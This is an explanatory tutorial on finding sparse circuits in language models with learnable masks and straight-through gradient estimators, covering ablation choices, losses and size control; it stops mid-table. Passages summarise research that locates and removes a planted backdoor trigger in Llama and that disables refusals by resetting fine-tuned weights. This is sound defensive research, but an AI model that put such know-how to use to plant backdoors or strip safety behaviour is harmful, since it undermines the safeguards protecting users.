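# Finding sparse circuits in language models with learnable masks and straight-through gradient estimators

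## What a circuit mask is and why it cannot be trained directly

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training sets the model's weights, often billions of them, but provides no description of what each part of the network does. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what those parts do. A common first step is to find which parts produce a particular behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request or completing a sentence with the right name.

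One way to find a circuit is to attach an on/off switch to every part of the model and look for a small set of parts that still produces the behaviour being studied when all the others are off. The list of switch settings is called a mask. Gradient descent, the method used to train the model's weights, cannot train the mask directly because it adjusts values a little at a time, and a switch has only two positions. The straight-through estimator is a widely used way around this problem, allowing the mask to be learned by gradient descent while the model's weights stay frozen.

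### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model with 124 million weights, is still the usual test case in this field. It has 12 layers, and each of its vectors has 768 numbers.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each token as a running sum called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Attention heads move information between tokens. For example, a head at the last word of a sentence can copy information about a name near the beginning. The heads are followed by a block of neurons, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. An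 MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

In the notation of Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, who leave out biases and normalisation, one layer does this:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_{h} \Delta_h(x_i) + \Delta_{\text{mlp}}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x_i$ is the stream as it enters layer $i$, $\Delta_h$ is what head $h$ adds, and $x_i^{\text{mid}}$ is the stream after all the heads in that layer have added their outputs. Programmers usually implement attention by concatenating the heads' outputs and multiplying the result by one large matrix, which Elhage and colleagues show is equivalent to the sum. The sum is more useful for masking because one can delete a single head's term without changing the terms of the other heads in that layer. However, the deletion changes the input to later layers, so it can change what their heads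 compute.

### Circuits

A circuit is a subset of the model's parts that is supposed to produce the behaviour under study. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small performs a task called indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues used a long series of interventions to find a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes by role.

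A unit is any part of the model that gets its own switch, and the researcher chooses how large the units are. A unit can be an attention head or a neuron, and *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) allows anything from a single weight to a whole layer. Other methods put the switches on the connections between parts. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 of these connections.

A model can have more than one circuit for the same task, so it is more accurate to say "a circuit for this task" than "the circuit for this task". Chen and colleagues found two sets of connections in GPT-2, one of 1,158 and one of 1,289, that each solve the name task on every test example. The two sets share 96 connections.

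### From a score to a switch

Each unit $i$ has a binary mask $b_i$. If $b_i = 1$, the unit's output passes through unchanged. If $b_i = 0$, the unit is ablated, which in the simplest version means setting its output to zero. For a head with output $z_i$, the rest of the network then receives $b_i z_i$. A circuit of heads in GPT-2 small is a string of 144 ones and zeros.

Training does not handle the ones and zeros themselves. Each unit has a selection score $s_i$, which can be any real number, and the sigmoid function squeezes that score into a soft mask between 0 and 1:

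$$m_i = \sigma(s_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_i}}$$

A threshold, usually 0.5, then turns the soft mask into the binary one, with $b_i = 1$ if $m_i > 0.5$ and $b_i = 0$ otherwise. Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, $b_i$ is 1 exactly when the score is positive.

| Selection score $s$ | Soft mask $m$ | Binary mask $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.993 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 0.475 | 0 |
| −5.0 | 0.007 | 0 |

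*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) uses this arrangement to search for heads that a model can do without. It starts every score at 5.0, so all heads begin switched on and the search works by removing them. Yu and colleagues use the same construction and also start with everything on.

The selection score is called a gate logit, a mask logit or a latent variable, depending on the paper. Some papers also reverse the mask values. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), for example, a value of 1 sets the head's contribution to zero. Below, a value of 1 always means that the component is on.

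### The size of the search

With 144 heads there are $2^{144}$ possible masks, about $2 \times 10^{43}$. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about $7 \times 10^{26}$ years. Knowing the size of the circuit in advance would not make the search feasible, because there are still roughly $3 \times 10^{28}$ ways to choose 26 heads out of 144. The search is even larger for MLP neurons, since GPT-2 small has 36,864 of them and the number of possible subsets has more than 11,000 digits.

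Testing GPT-2 small's attention heads individually takes only 144 experiments, but it can miss a set of heads that does together what none of them can do alone. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) reports experiments that swapped in the outputs of chosen heads from another prompt and scored the effect, with a threshold of 0.9 for calling a set sufficient. No single head scored above 0.073, and none of the 10,296 pairs scored above 0.466, yet one set of three heads passed the threshold. Testing all 487,344 sets of three is still possible for a model this small, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the set and of the model.

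Redundancy causes the reverse error, making an important head look dispensable. The name-task circuit includes backup heads that stay mostly inactive until someone ablates the main heads, then take over. Ablating one main head alone may therefore barely impair the behaviour.

De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) had argued for searching jointly in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, using an LSTM, an older type of language model. Earlier researchers had zeroed its neurons one at a time and found two that govern whether a verb comes out singular or plural. Over 25 runs, the joint search always selected one of those two and selected the other in 44% of runs. It also always selected two neurons that the earlier search had missed. Searching jointly may not explain the whole difference, because De Cao and colleagues also learned a replacement value for each neuron's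 output, where the earlier work had used zero.

### Why the scores receive no signal

The loss measures how badly the network is doing. For every adjustable number, gradient descent computes the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would change if that number rose slightly. It then moves each number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

Gradients are attractive for circuit search because a single backward pass through the network computes the slopes for all the scores, whether there are 144 or 36,864. Each unit's slope depends on which other units are on at the time, so the search accounts for interactions between units from the start.

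Now put the threshold in the way. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss $L$ with respect to a selection score is a product:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} \cdot \frac{\partial b_i}{\partial s_i}$$

Backpropagation can compute the first factor because the network can multiply a head's output by 0.99 as easily as by 1, so the loss has a measurable response to a slight weakening of the head. The second factor prevents training because it is zero. If a head's score drops from 5.0 to 4.9, its binary mask stays at 1, so the network computes exactly what it did before and the loss does not change. The gradient with respect to the score is therefore zero, even if switching the head off would double the loss. Each update subtracts a multiple of zero, so the score stays at 5.0 throughout training.

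The only exception is the point $s_i = 0$, where the mask jumps from 0 to 1 and has no finite slope. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) describe the general case in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*. The derivative of a binary unit is zero almost everywhere and infinite at the threshold, so no gradient can flow through the unit. The signs of the 144 scores divide the space of possible scores into $2^{144}$ regions, one for each possible circuit, and the loss is constant within each region. The loss can jump at the boundaries between regions, but a method that uses only the local gradient cannot detect those jumps.

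Penalizing the circuit's size does not help. Many methods keep the circuit small by adding a term to the loss that grows with the sum of the soft masks. This term has a gradient because the sigmoid is smooth, but the gradient does not depend on whether a head is vital or useless. If every score starts at 5.0 and only the penalty supplies a signal, all the scores fall together and every head switches off at the same step.

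The difficulty is much older than language models. Early artificial neurons had hard thresholds, and Bengio and colleagues recall that this same flatness led researchers to replace them with sigmoid units when backpropagation arrived in the 1980s.

### Ways round the flat steps

Most circuit searches take one of three approaches. Some test units one at a time instead of using gradients to train the masks. One example is ACDC, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It works backwards from the output and deletes each connection whose removal barely changes the model's predictions. Others drop the threshold during training, learn soft masks and make them binary afterwards, as *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) does for whole blocks, heads and neurons. The rest use a straight-through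 estimator, which runs the network with binary masks but replaces the step's slope with that of a smooth function when computing gradients.

All three have produced results. For a task about comparing years, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The ACDC paper also reports that the method fails in some settings, and that in one case the order in which it visited the connections changed the outcome.

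Another option, from statistics, is REINFORCE, which samples masks at random and shifts probability towards those that did well, so it needs no slope through the step. De Cao and colleagues compared it with their own soft masks, drawn from the hard concrete distribution, which often gives values of exactly 0 or 1. At the same sparsity setting, REINFORCE took 3.6 hours and their method took half an hour. REINFORCE also ended with more neurons (6.0 on average against 4.3) and lower accuracy (87.6% against 92.3%).

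### Where the idea came from

The straight-through estimator began as a remark in a lecture. Bengio and colleagues, who named it, credit lecture 15b of Geoffrey Hinton's 2012 online course, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*. Based on the course slides, they appear to have meant 15d, which covers compressing documents into short binary codes, rather than 15b, which covers deep autoencoders. In the slides, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues credit Alex Krizhevsky with finding that the units holding the code could be random and binary during training. On the forward pass, each unit output 1 with the probability given by its sigmoid, and 0 otherwise. The backward pass treated each unit as if it had output the probability itself.

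Bengio and colleagues then tested the straight-through estimator against three others on a problem similar to masking. Their network classified handwritten digits, and 2,000 gates switched its 2,000 hidden units on and off, with about a tenth of them on at any time. The straight-through estimator had the lowest test error, 1.39%, compared with 1.87% to 1.96% for the other three. The test used one small network with a single gated layer, and its gates depended on the input, whereas a circuit mask is the same for all inputs.

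Between 2019 and 2021, masks entered the study of language models through pruning, the practice of deleting parts of a network to make it smaller. In 2019, Paul Michel and colleagues ranked attention heads by importance to prune them, and Elena Voita and colleagues used learned masks to prune heads in a translation model. By 2021, the aim had shifted towards explaining networks. Steven Cao and colleagues trained masks over a model's components to find subnetworks that carry linguistic information, and Róbert Csordás and colleagues masked weights to see whether networks divide into modules.

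Circuit research adopted learned masks a little later. Chen and colleagues date the change to Edge Pruning, a 2024 method that chose connections through a single optimisation instead of a long series of deletions. DiscoGP followed with a straight-through estimator and a Gumbel-sigmoid, a soft mask with random noise added to its score. Several searches from 2026 applied that combination to attention heads, including *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, which looks for the heads that let material in the prompt influence a model's predictions.

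Researchers still use the older approach of testing heads individually. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used it alongside a straight-through mask to study how models report tampering with their internal activations. The mask identified groups of 32 heads that together affect whether the model reports a change at all. Individual testing was enough to find the heads that help select which position the model names, since one or two heads stood out from the rest in each of three models.

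## Setting up the search: what to mask, what replaces it, and the loss

Before training the masks, the researcher decides which parts of the model get a mask, what an ablated part outputs, what the loss rewards and how to control the circuit's size. Any of these decisions can change which circuit the search finds, even when the model and the behaviour stay the same.

### Choosing the units

Yu and colleagues' SafeSeek framework can mix units of different sizes in one search, for example masking heads in the attention blocks and neurons in the MLPs, as long as the units don't overlap. Small units can separate functions that share a head or a layer, but there are more masks to train and the resulting circuit is harder to interpret.

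Single weights are the hardest to interpret. A neuron stays active as long as any of its incoming weights survives, so a search can delete many weights and still leave nearly every neuron on. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* reports this for DiscoGP, which masks both weights and connections and removed at most 0.1% of the neurons in GPT-2's MLPs on the name task. Weight masks make more sense for studying what fine-tuning changed. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) masked the weight differences between Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its base model. Resetting 1% of the weights to their base values was enough to stop the model's refusals, and it kept its other abilities.

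Unlike masks on units, masks on connections show which parts of the model pass information to which. But the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of units, so researchers who mask connections usually stop at whole heads and MLP blocks. On GPT-2 small, Edge Pruning, which masks connections, took 33 GB of memory and 46 minutes, while multi-granular node pruning, which masks units, took 6.3 GB and about 6 minutes.

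Node pruning masks blocks, heads and neurons in the same run, so there is no need to choose one size of component. In GPT-2 small, this takes 55,465 trainable values. Switching off a block also switches off everything inside it. On the name task, the search removed half of the MLP blocks, 76% of the heads and 74% of the neurons in the MLPs' first layers. The remaining circuit still predicted the right name 95.8% of the time.

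Yu and colleagues compared heads with neurons directly, defining a neuron more broadly than most researchers do. For an input vector $x$ and any weight matrix $W$ in the model, they count every entry of $\sigma(x^\top W)$ as a neuron, including each entry of an attention head's query vector.

Their test case was a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give a fixed refusal whenever a prompt began with a certain nonsense phrase. Then they searched for units whose removal would disable the trigger. The table gives the results in percent, along with scores on two general tests, GSM8K (maths word problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions).

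| Units masked | Share removed | Trigger works, familiar prompts | Trigger works, new kind of prompt | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (backdoored model) | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 72.5 | 68.8 |
| Neurons, broad definition | 0.42% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 72.0 | 67.2 |
| Heads | 3.61% | 6.6 | 14.4 | 72.9 | 68.1 |
| Heads and MLP neurons | 1.37% of heads, 0.59% of neurons | 0.8 | 1.6 | 65.1 | 67.5 |

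Removing neurons gave the cleanest result. Removing only heads (37 of the model's 1,024) left the trigger working on about one in seven new prompts. The mixed mask nearly eliminated the backdoor but lowered the maths score by seven points. Unit size may not explain all of these differences, because in the heads-only run Yu and colleagues also dropped the part of the loss that trains a separate backdoor circuit. The same confound affects their search for the units behind refusals, where removing 0.32% of neurons let 96.1% of harmful requests through, while removing 8.89% of heads let through only 60.2%.

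### Are neurons good units?

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B and found that neurons gave circuits as small and as faithful as sparse autoencoder features did. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-describes the model's activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. It is the usual alternative to neurons, which many researchers have doubted are sensible units because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. About 200 neurons were nearly enough to reproduce the behaviour. This count treats a neuron at two positions in the sentence as two units, so a mask that treats all positions alike selects units less precisely.

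The position of the mask within the MLP affects the size of the circuit. An MLP expands its input into many neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, then compresses the result and adds it to the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues got circuits about 100 times smaller by selecting neurons before the compression than by selecting entries of the compressed output. They attribute this to the nonlinear function, which acts on each neuron individually and so encourages features to line up with neurons. Nothing similar happens to the compressed output. SafeSeek defines "neuron" broadly enough to include both, so many of its "neurons" are output entries, and there is no particular reason for the model's features to line up with those.

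*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared MLP neurons with the features of transcoders. A transcoder is a learned replacement for an MLP, built so that few of its features are active at once. Across 13 public transcoders, around half of the active features in late layers each matched a single neuron of the original model, but few did in early layers. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones mixed several meanings, and masking the neuron removes both the strong and the weak activations. Neurons also did badly on narrow concepts. For specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did.

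The broadest survey, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that recur across ten million prompts. One group of six makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing all six changed the probability of the model's top prediction by 0.42 on average, while removing any one had almost no effect. But groups of up to 128 neurons explained at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts, and the contributions of twelve or more layers on only 3.3%. The search may have missed groups that would explain some of the remaining prompts, but these results are a reason not to assume that an arbitrary behaviour has a small neuron circuit.

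All three studies chose neurons by gradient scores or activation strength instead of using learned masks. Their results are relevant to choosing which units to mask, but provide little evidence about how well a mask search would find them.

### What an ablated unit outputs

A masked unit passes on a mixture of its own output $z_i$ and a replacement $r_i$:

$$\tilde{z}_i = m_i z_i + (1 - m_i)\, r_i$$

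| Replacement $r_i$ | What the search needs |
|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing extra |
| The unit's average output | A set of prompts to average over |
| The unit's output on a contrasting prompt | A matched partner for every prompt |
| A learned constant | Extra training, one value or vector per unit |

Zero is a convenient replacement value, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. A head might output nearly the same vector on every prompt, and later layers will have adapted to that vector. Zeroing the head removes this constant part as well as any information about the prompt, so the head can look vital to a behaviour it has little to do with.

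Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later layers needed, and only this kind of damage shows that the unit mattered. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or ends up in a state that never occurred in training.

Their solution, optimal ablation, replaces the unit with whichever constant does least harm:

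$$a_i^* = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, z_i = a),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the full model's output on prompt $x$, $M(x; z_i = a)$ is its output with the unit fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. Fixing the unit at a constant removes all the information it carried about the prompt. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less harm on average than the best constant, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the expected losses for constants and cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

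The difference was large when Li and Janson ablated each head and MLP block of GPT-2 small on the name task. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant increased the loss by only 11% as much as replacing it with zero, 33% as much as using the component's average output, and 18% as much as using its output on a random other prompt. By their account, most of the damage from zeroing was spoofing.

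In a mask search, gradient descent can train the constants alongside the selection scores, starting each constant at the unit's average. De Cao and colleagues had already learned replacement values this way. ACDC cannot easily do this because the best constants depend on which other parts are off, so it would have to retrain them for every candidate circuit. At 1,000 connections, Li and Janson's circuits had 62% lower loss with learned constants than with averages, and 32% lower loss than with values from contrasting prompts.

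A learned constant can encode information about the task, even though it cannot encode anything specific to one prompt. If the behaviour is the same on every prompt, as with a fixed refusal, the constant could push the model towards that refusal by itself. Optimal ablation is safer when the right answer varies from prompt to prompt, as it does in the name task.

### Finding a circuit or building one

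*Multi-Granular Node Pruning* raises a more basic objection to zeros and averages, which is that choosing which parts of a network to delete can be a way of training it. According to the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, a large enough network with random weights already contains subnetworks that can do a given task. A trained language model has even more useful parts to choose from. When hundreds of units output zero, later layers receive inputs unlike any from training, and the search can select whichever remaining units happen to give the right answers on those inputs. The circuit would then perform the task in a way that the full model never does.

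The paper's remedy is to run two prompts through the model together. The original prompt might be "The war started in 1950 and ended in 19", after which the model should favour numbers above 50. The altered prompt is the same sentence with 1901 as the starting year. A unit that is on passes on its output for the original prompt, and a unit that is off passes on its output for the altered one. The circuit therefore has to contain the units that distinguish the two prompts. For tasks such as choosing a pronoun, the altered prompt has the opposite answer, so units that are off push the model towards a mistake.

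The results are consistent with this argument. DiscoGP, which replaces masked units with zeros, found a circuit for the name task that was 93.1% accurate and favored the right name more strongly than any other circuit in the comparison. But its full set of next-token probabilities was about 14 times further from the original model's than the node-pruning circuit's was, as we would expect if the search had invented a solution. DiscoGP also masks different units, though, so the replacement value may not be the cause.

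Contrasting prompts have drawbacks too. The second prompt must have the same length as the original and differ only in what matters, which is easy to arrange for templates but hard for open-ended requests. Because the two prompts share most of their content, the ablated units still supply whatever they have in common. A circuit can therefore leave out the units that detect that a sentence is about a war or predict that a year comes next. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of models trained with most of their weights at zero, found that swapping in activations from other prompts made good scores much easier to reach but led to unsatisfying circuits. Using average activations instead gave more complete circuits.

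No replacement is best in every respect. Contrasting prompts protect best against an invented circuit when the task has natural pairs, and averages are a reasonable default for other tasks. A faithfulness score means little unless the replacement is reported with it. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) rescored the 26-head circuit for the name task, measuring how much of the full model's preference for the right name it recovered. The circuit scored 0.96 with averages, 0.91 with learned constants and 0.64 with contrasting prompts.

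### A loss for faithfulness and size

The basic loss has one term for matching the full model and another for keeping few units:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{full}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{mask}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the full and masked models give to every possible next token $v$:

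$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_v p_{\text{full}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{full}}(v)}{p_{\text{mask}}(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. Suppose the full model gives "John" 0.9 and "Mary" 0.1. A masked model that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has a divergence of about 0.23, although the right name is still more likely. One that gives 0.1 and 0.9 has a divergence of about 1.76. The second term of the loss is the sum of the soft masks, and its weight $\lambda$ sets how much the divergence may rise when the search removes another unit.

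Some searches train the mask to favor the right answer rather than to match the model's output. Arora, Acharya and colleagues train their masks to widen the gap between the model's raw scores, or logits, for the right and wrong answers. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. Their circuits averaged 5.6, the best on the leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up, which means their logit gaps were far larger than the full model's. This objective helps find parts that promote an answer, but the resulting circuits don't faithfully reproduce the model's behavior. The paper calls the unbounded score a flaw in the benchmark and adds a measure that counts only how often the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one.

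Node pruning combines the two aims by adding to the KL divergence a term that penalises the circuit when the right answer leads the wrong one by less than a set margin. Beyond that margin the term is zero, so it does not reward a larger lead.

A KL loss does not guarantee a faithful circuit either. Zhang and colleagues checked whether circuits for the name task reproduce the model's mistakes. With averages as replacements, Edge Pruning's KL-trained circuit gave the model's answer on only 11.4% of the prompts that the model gets wrong. GPT-2 small makes few mistakes on this task (225 in one set of 26,000 prompts), so they barely affect an average over prompts. Their rarity is only part of the explanation, because circuits also reproduced mistakes less well on a set of science questions where the model was wrong 38% of the time. There, a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of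 the right answers and 54.4% of the wrong ones.

When Zhang and colleagues gave mistakes half of the total KL weight in a search with ACDC, agreement on the name-task mistakes rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

### Losses that test the rest of the network

A low KL loss shows that the kept units are enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the model needs them. GPT-2 has at least two nearly separate sets of connections that solve the name task, and either would have a low loss. To test necessity during training, the loss must also depend on what the model does without the kept units.

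Some searches test only the removal. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* looks for the heads behind contextual entrainment, the tendency of a model to repeat tokens from earlier in the prompt. After "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", for example, Llama-3.1-8B becomes more likely to answer "Tokyo". The search zeroes heads to restore the preference for "Beijing". Let $G(x)$ be the right answer's logit minus the distractor's, and let $n$ be the number of heads. With 1 meaning on, the loss is:

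$$L = -\mathbb{E}_x\big[G_{\text{mask}}(x) - G_{\text{full}}(x)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i (1 - m_i)$$

The penalty now falls on units that are off, because the search should remove as few heads as possible.

This loss has no term for preserving the model's other abilities. On separate fact-completion prompts without a distractor, the full model had the right answer among its top three predictions 82.9% of the time. Removing heads found from a single type of relation lowered this to 78.5% on average, and to 72.3% for heads found from capital cities. Removing heads found from all 19 types of relation together gave 84.1%. Varied training prompts can therefore partly make up for the missing term, presumably because removing a head that stores facts about capitals does not help on other relations.

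SafeSeek builds the protection into the loss by training two masks at once. Each unit has a soft mask $c_i$ for a clean network, which should behave normally, and another, $d_i$, for a backdoor circuit, which should contain the hidden behaviour. Write $x$ for an ordinary prompt, $x^t$ for the same prompt with the trigger, $y$ for the attacker's chosen response and $\ell$ for a measure of mismatch. With equal weights, the losses for the two networks are:

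$$L_{\text{clean}} = \ell\big(\text{clean}(x), \text{full}(x)\big) + \ell\big(\text{clean}(x^t), \text{full}(x)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{backdoor}} = \ell\big(\text{backdoor}(x^t), y\big) - \ell\big(\text{backdoor}(x), \text{full}(x)\big)$$

The clean network has to answer normally with or without the trigger. The backdoor circuit has to give the attacker's response when the trigger is present and differ from the full model on ordinary prompts. That last requirement is weak because its term has a minus sign in the loss, so a circuit can easily meet it by outputting nonsense on ordinary prompts.

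A third term controls the sizes and the overlap:

$$L_{\text{size}} = \sum_i \big[\alpha\, c_i d_i + \beta\,(1 - c_i) + \gamma\, d_i\big]$$

For neurons, Yu and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 5$. The penalty for a unit is then 0 if it is only in the clean network, 0.5 if it is in neither network, 5.5 if it is only in the backdoor circuit and 6 if it is in both. This strongly favours a small backdoor circuit but hardly discourages sharing, because keeping a backdoor unit in the clean network as well adds only 0.5.

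In Llama, the backdoor circuit kept 1.7% of the units and reproduced the backdoor every time. Yu and colleagues report that its overlap with the clean network was also 1.7% of all units, and take this small overlap as evidence that the backdoor is separate from the model's normal abilities. Both are shares of all units, so the clean network contains almost the whole backdoor circuit. Most of the 0.42% of units whose removal disables the backdoor must then lie outside the circuit that reproduces it.

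So nearly the same units produce the backdoor when everything else outputs zero, but not inside the clean network. We would expect this if zeroing had let the search build a new solution. Rounding could hide a few units that belong only to the backdoor circuit, and those could be the ones that matter. Either way, a penalty on overlap does not guarantee separate circuits, and the overlap is worth reporting as a share of the smaller circuit instead of the whole model.

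### Controlling the size

With a penalty weight, the researcher sets $\lambda$ and training determines how many units remain. This is useful when nobody knows how large the circuit should be, but a good value is hard to find. In node pruning, where $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, performance held steady up to 0.975 in GPT-2 but only to about 0.85 in Llama-3.2-1B before falling sharply. Searches that mask both heads and neurons need a separate weight for each, because there are far more neurons than heads. For the backdoor circuit, Yu and colleagues used 0.1 for heads and 10 for neurons. Each new circuit size also needs a new training run. When Arora, Acharya and colleagues trained penalty-based masks at a range of sizes for comparison, they used about 50 times as much compute as their own method needed.

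Their method fixes the count $k$ instead and has no penalty term. It adds the same number $c$ to every selection score, choosing $c$ so that the soft masks sum to $k$:

$$m_i = \sigma(s_i + c), \qquad \sum_i m_i = k$$

If four units have scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3, then for $k = 2$, $c$ is 0 and the soft masks are 0.95, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.05. For $k = 1$, $c$ is about −2.12 and the masks fall to 0.71, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01. Changing $k$ does not change the order of the units, so a smaller circuit always sits inside a larger one. Each training step draws a new $k$ at random, so a single ranking of units is trained for every circuit size. A fixed count makes circuits easy to compare, but the researcher still has to look at performance across sizes to find how many units the behaviour needs.

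One can also train with a penalty, ignore how many units it selects, and take a chosen number from the top of the ranking afterwards. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* trains its head masks with $\lambda = 0.025$, ranks all 1,024 heads by selection score and removes the top 80. The paper chose 80 after trying 20, 40, 60 and 80 on held-out prompts and weighing the recovery against the harm to prompts without a distractor.

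The study measures recovery as the fraction of the preference for the right answer lost to the distractor that removing the heads restores. For the search over all relations, recovery was 0.21 with 20 heads, 0.72 with 40 and 1.46 with 80, while 80 random heads gave −0.09. Recovery was still rising at the largest size tried, so 80 is not a natural boundary of the circuit. A value above 1 means that zeroing the heads did more than undo the distractor's effect. Replacing the heads' outputs at the answer position with their outputs on the prompt without a distractor gave a recovery of 0.60. The heads therefore do carry the distractor's influence, but part of the 1.46 comes from the zeroing itself.

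Cutting a ranking of heads at different points gives circuits of every size from one run. But the loss trained the heads as a group, so the top 20 heads from a good group of 80 may not be a good group of 20. In the study, for example, the main search's top 20 heads gave a recovery of 0.21, while the 20 heads that the separate searches for each relation selected most often gave 0.36. With 80 heads, the main search did better, with a recovery of 1.46 compared to 1.35.

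## Building a mask that is binary forwards and trainable backwards

The threshold stops the gradient from reaching the selection scores, whichever loss the researcher chooses. The straight-through estimator works around this with one extra line of code.

### The formula

The soft mask $m_i = \sigma(s_i)$ and the binary mask $b_i$, with its threshold of 0.5, are the same as before. The network receives neither of these directly. It receives a combination of the two:

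$$\hat m_i = m_i + \mathrm{sg}(b_i - m_i)$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient operation, which returns its input unchanged, but backpropagation treats its output as a constant. In PyTorch, it is `detach`.

On the forward pass the stop-gradient does nothing, so the soft mask cancels and $\hat m_i = m_i + b_i - m_i = b_i$. A score of 0.2, for example, gives a soft mask of 0.55 and a binary mask of 1. The network receives 0.55 + 0.45 = 1. On the backward pass the bracket is a constant with a slope of zero, which leaves only the slope of the soft mask:

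$$\frac{\partial \hat m_i}{\partial s_i} = \frac{\partial m_i}{\partial s_i} + 0 = m_i(1 - m_i)$$

In pseudocode, a whole search looks like this:

```
s = starting scores, one per unit
repeat:
    m    = sigmoid(s)                   # soft masks
    b    = 1 where m > 0.5, else 0      # binary masks
    mask = m + stop_gradient(b - m)     # value of b, slope of m
    out  = model(prompts, mask)         # model weights frozen
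    loss = mismatch(out, full_model(prompts)) + lambda * sum(m)
    s    = s - learning_rate * gradient(loss, s)
```

With `mask = m` instead, this would be a soft-mask search. With `mask = b`, only the penalty would move the scores.

By the chain rule, the gradient on a score is now a product of two numbers that are both usable:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat m_i} \cdot m_i(1 - m_i)$$

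Backpropagation through the frozen model gives the first factor, even for units that are off, as long as the program computes their output before multiplying it by zero. If the program skipped those units to save time, they would get no gradient that could turn them back on. The second factor is largest at the threshold, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.0066 at a score of 5 or −5.

The sign is ≈ because the true slope is still zero and the right-hand side is a substitute for it. Even if the substitute can change the scores, it may not change them in a way that leads to good circuits.

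### Two heads, worked by hand

Suppose two heads produce a model's preference for the right name. The full model's logit difference is 2.1, of which a strong head adds 2.0 and a weak head adds 0.1. The circuit's logit difference is $D = 2.0\,b_1 + 0.1\,b_2$, and the loss is the squared error plus a small penalty:

$$L = (2.1 - D)^2 + 0.1\,(m_1 + m_2)$$

If each head that stays on adds the full penalty of 0.1, the total loss is 0.20 with both heads, 0.11 with only the strong head, and 4.41 with neither. The search should therefore keep only the strong head.

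Let $a_i$ be what head $i$ adds to the logit difference. The gradient on its score is:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} \approx \big[-2a_i(2.1 - D) + 0.1\big]\; m_i(1 - m_i)$$

Both scores start at 0.2. The learning rate is 1, so each update subtracts this gradient from the score. The last two columns of the table show the value of the term in square brackets, which is positive when the update will lower the score.

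| Updates so far | Strong head's score | Weak head's score | Heads on | Bracket, strong | Bracket, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | both | 0.10 | 0.10 |
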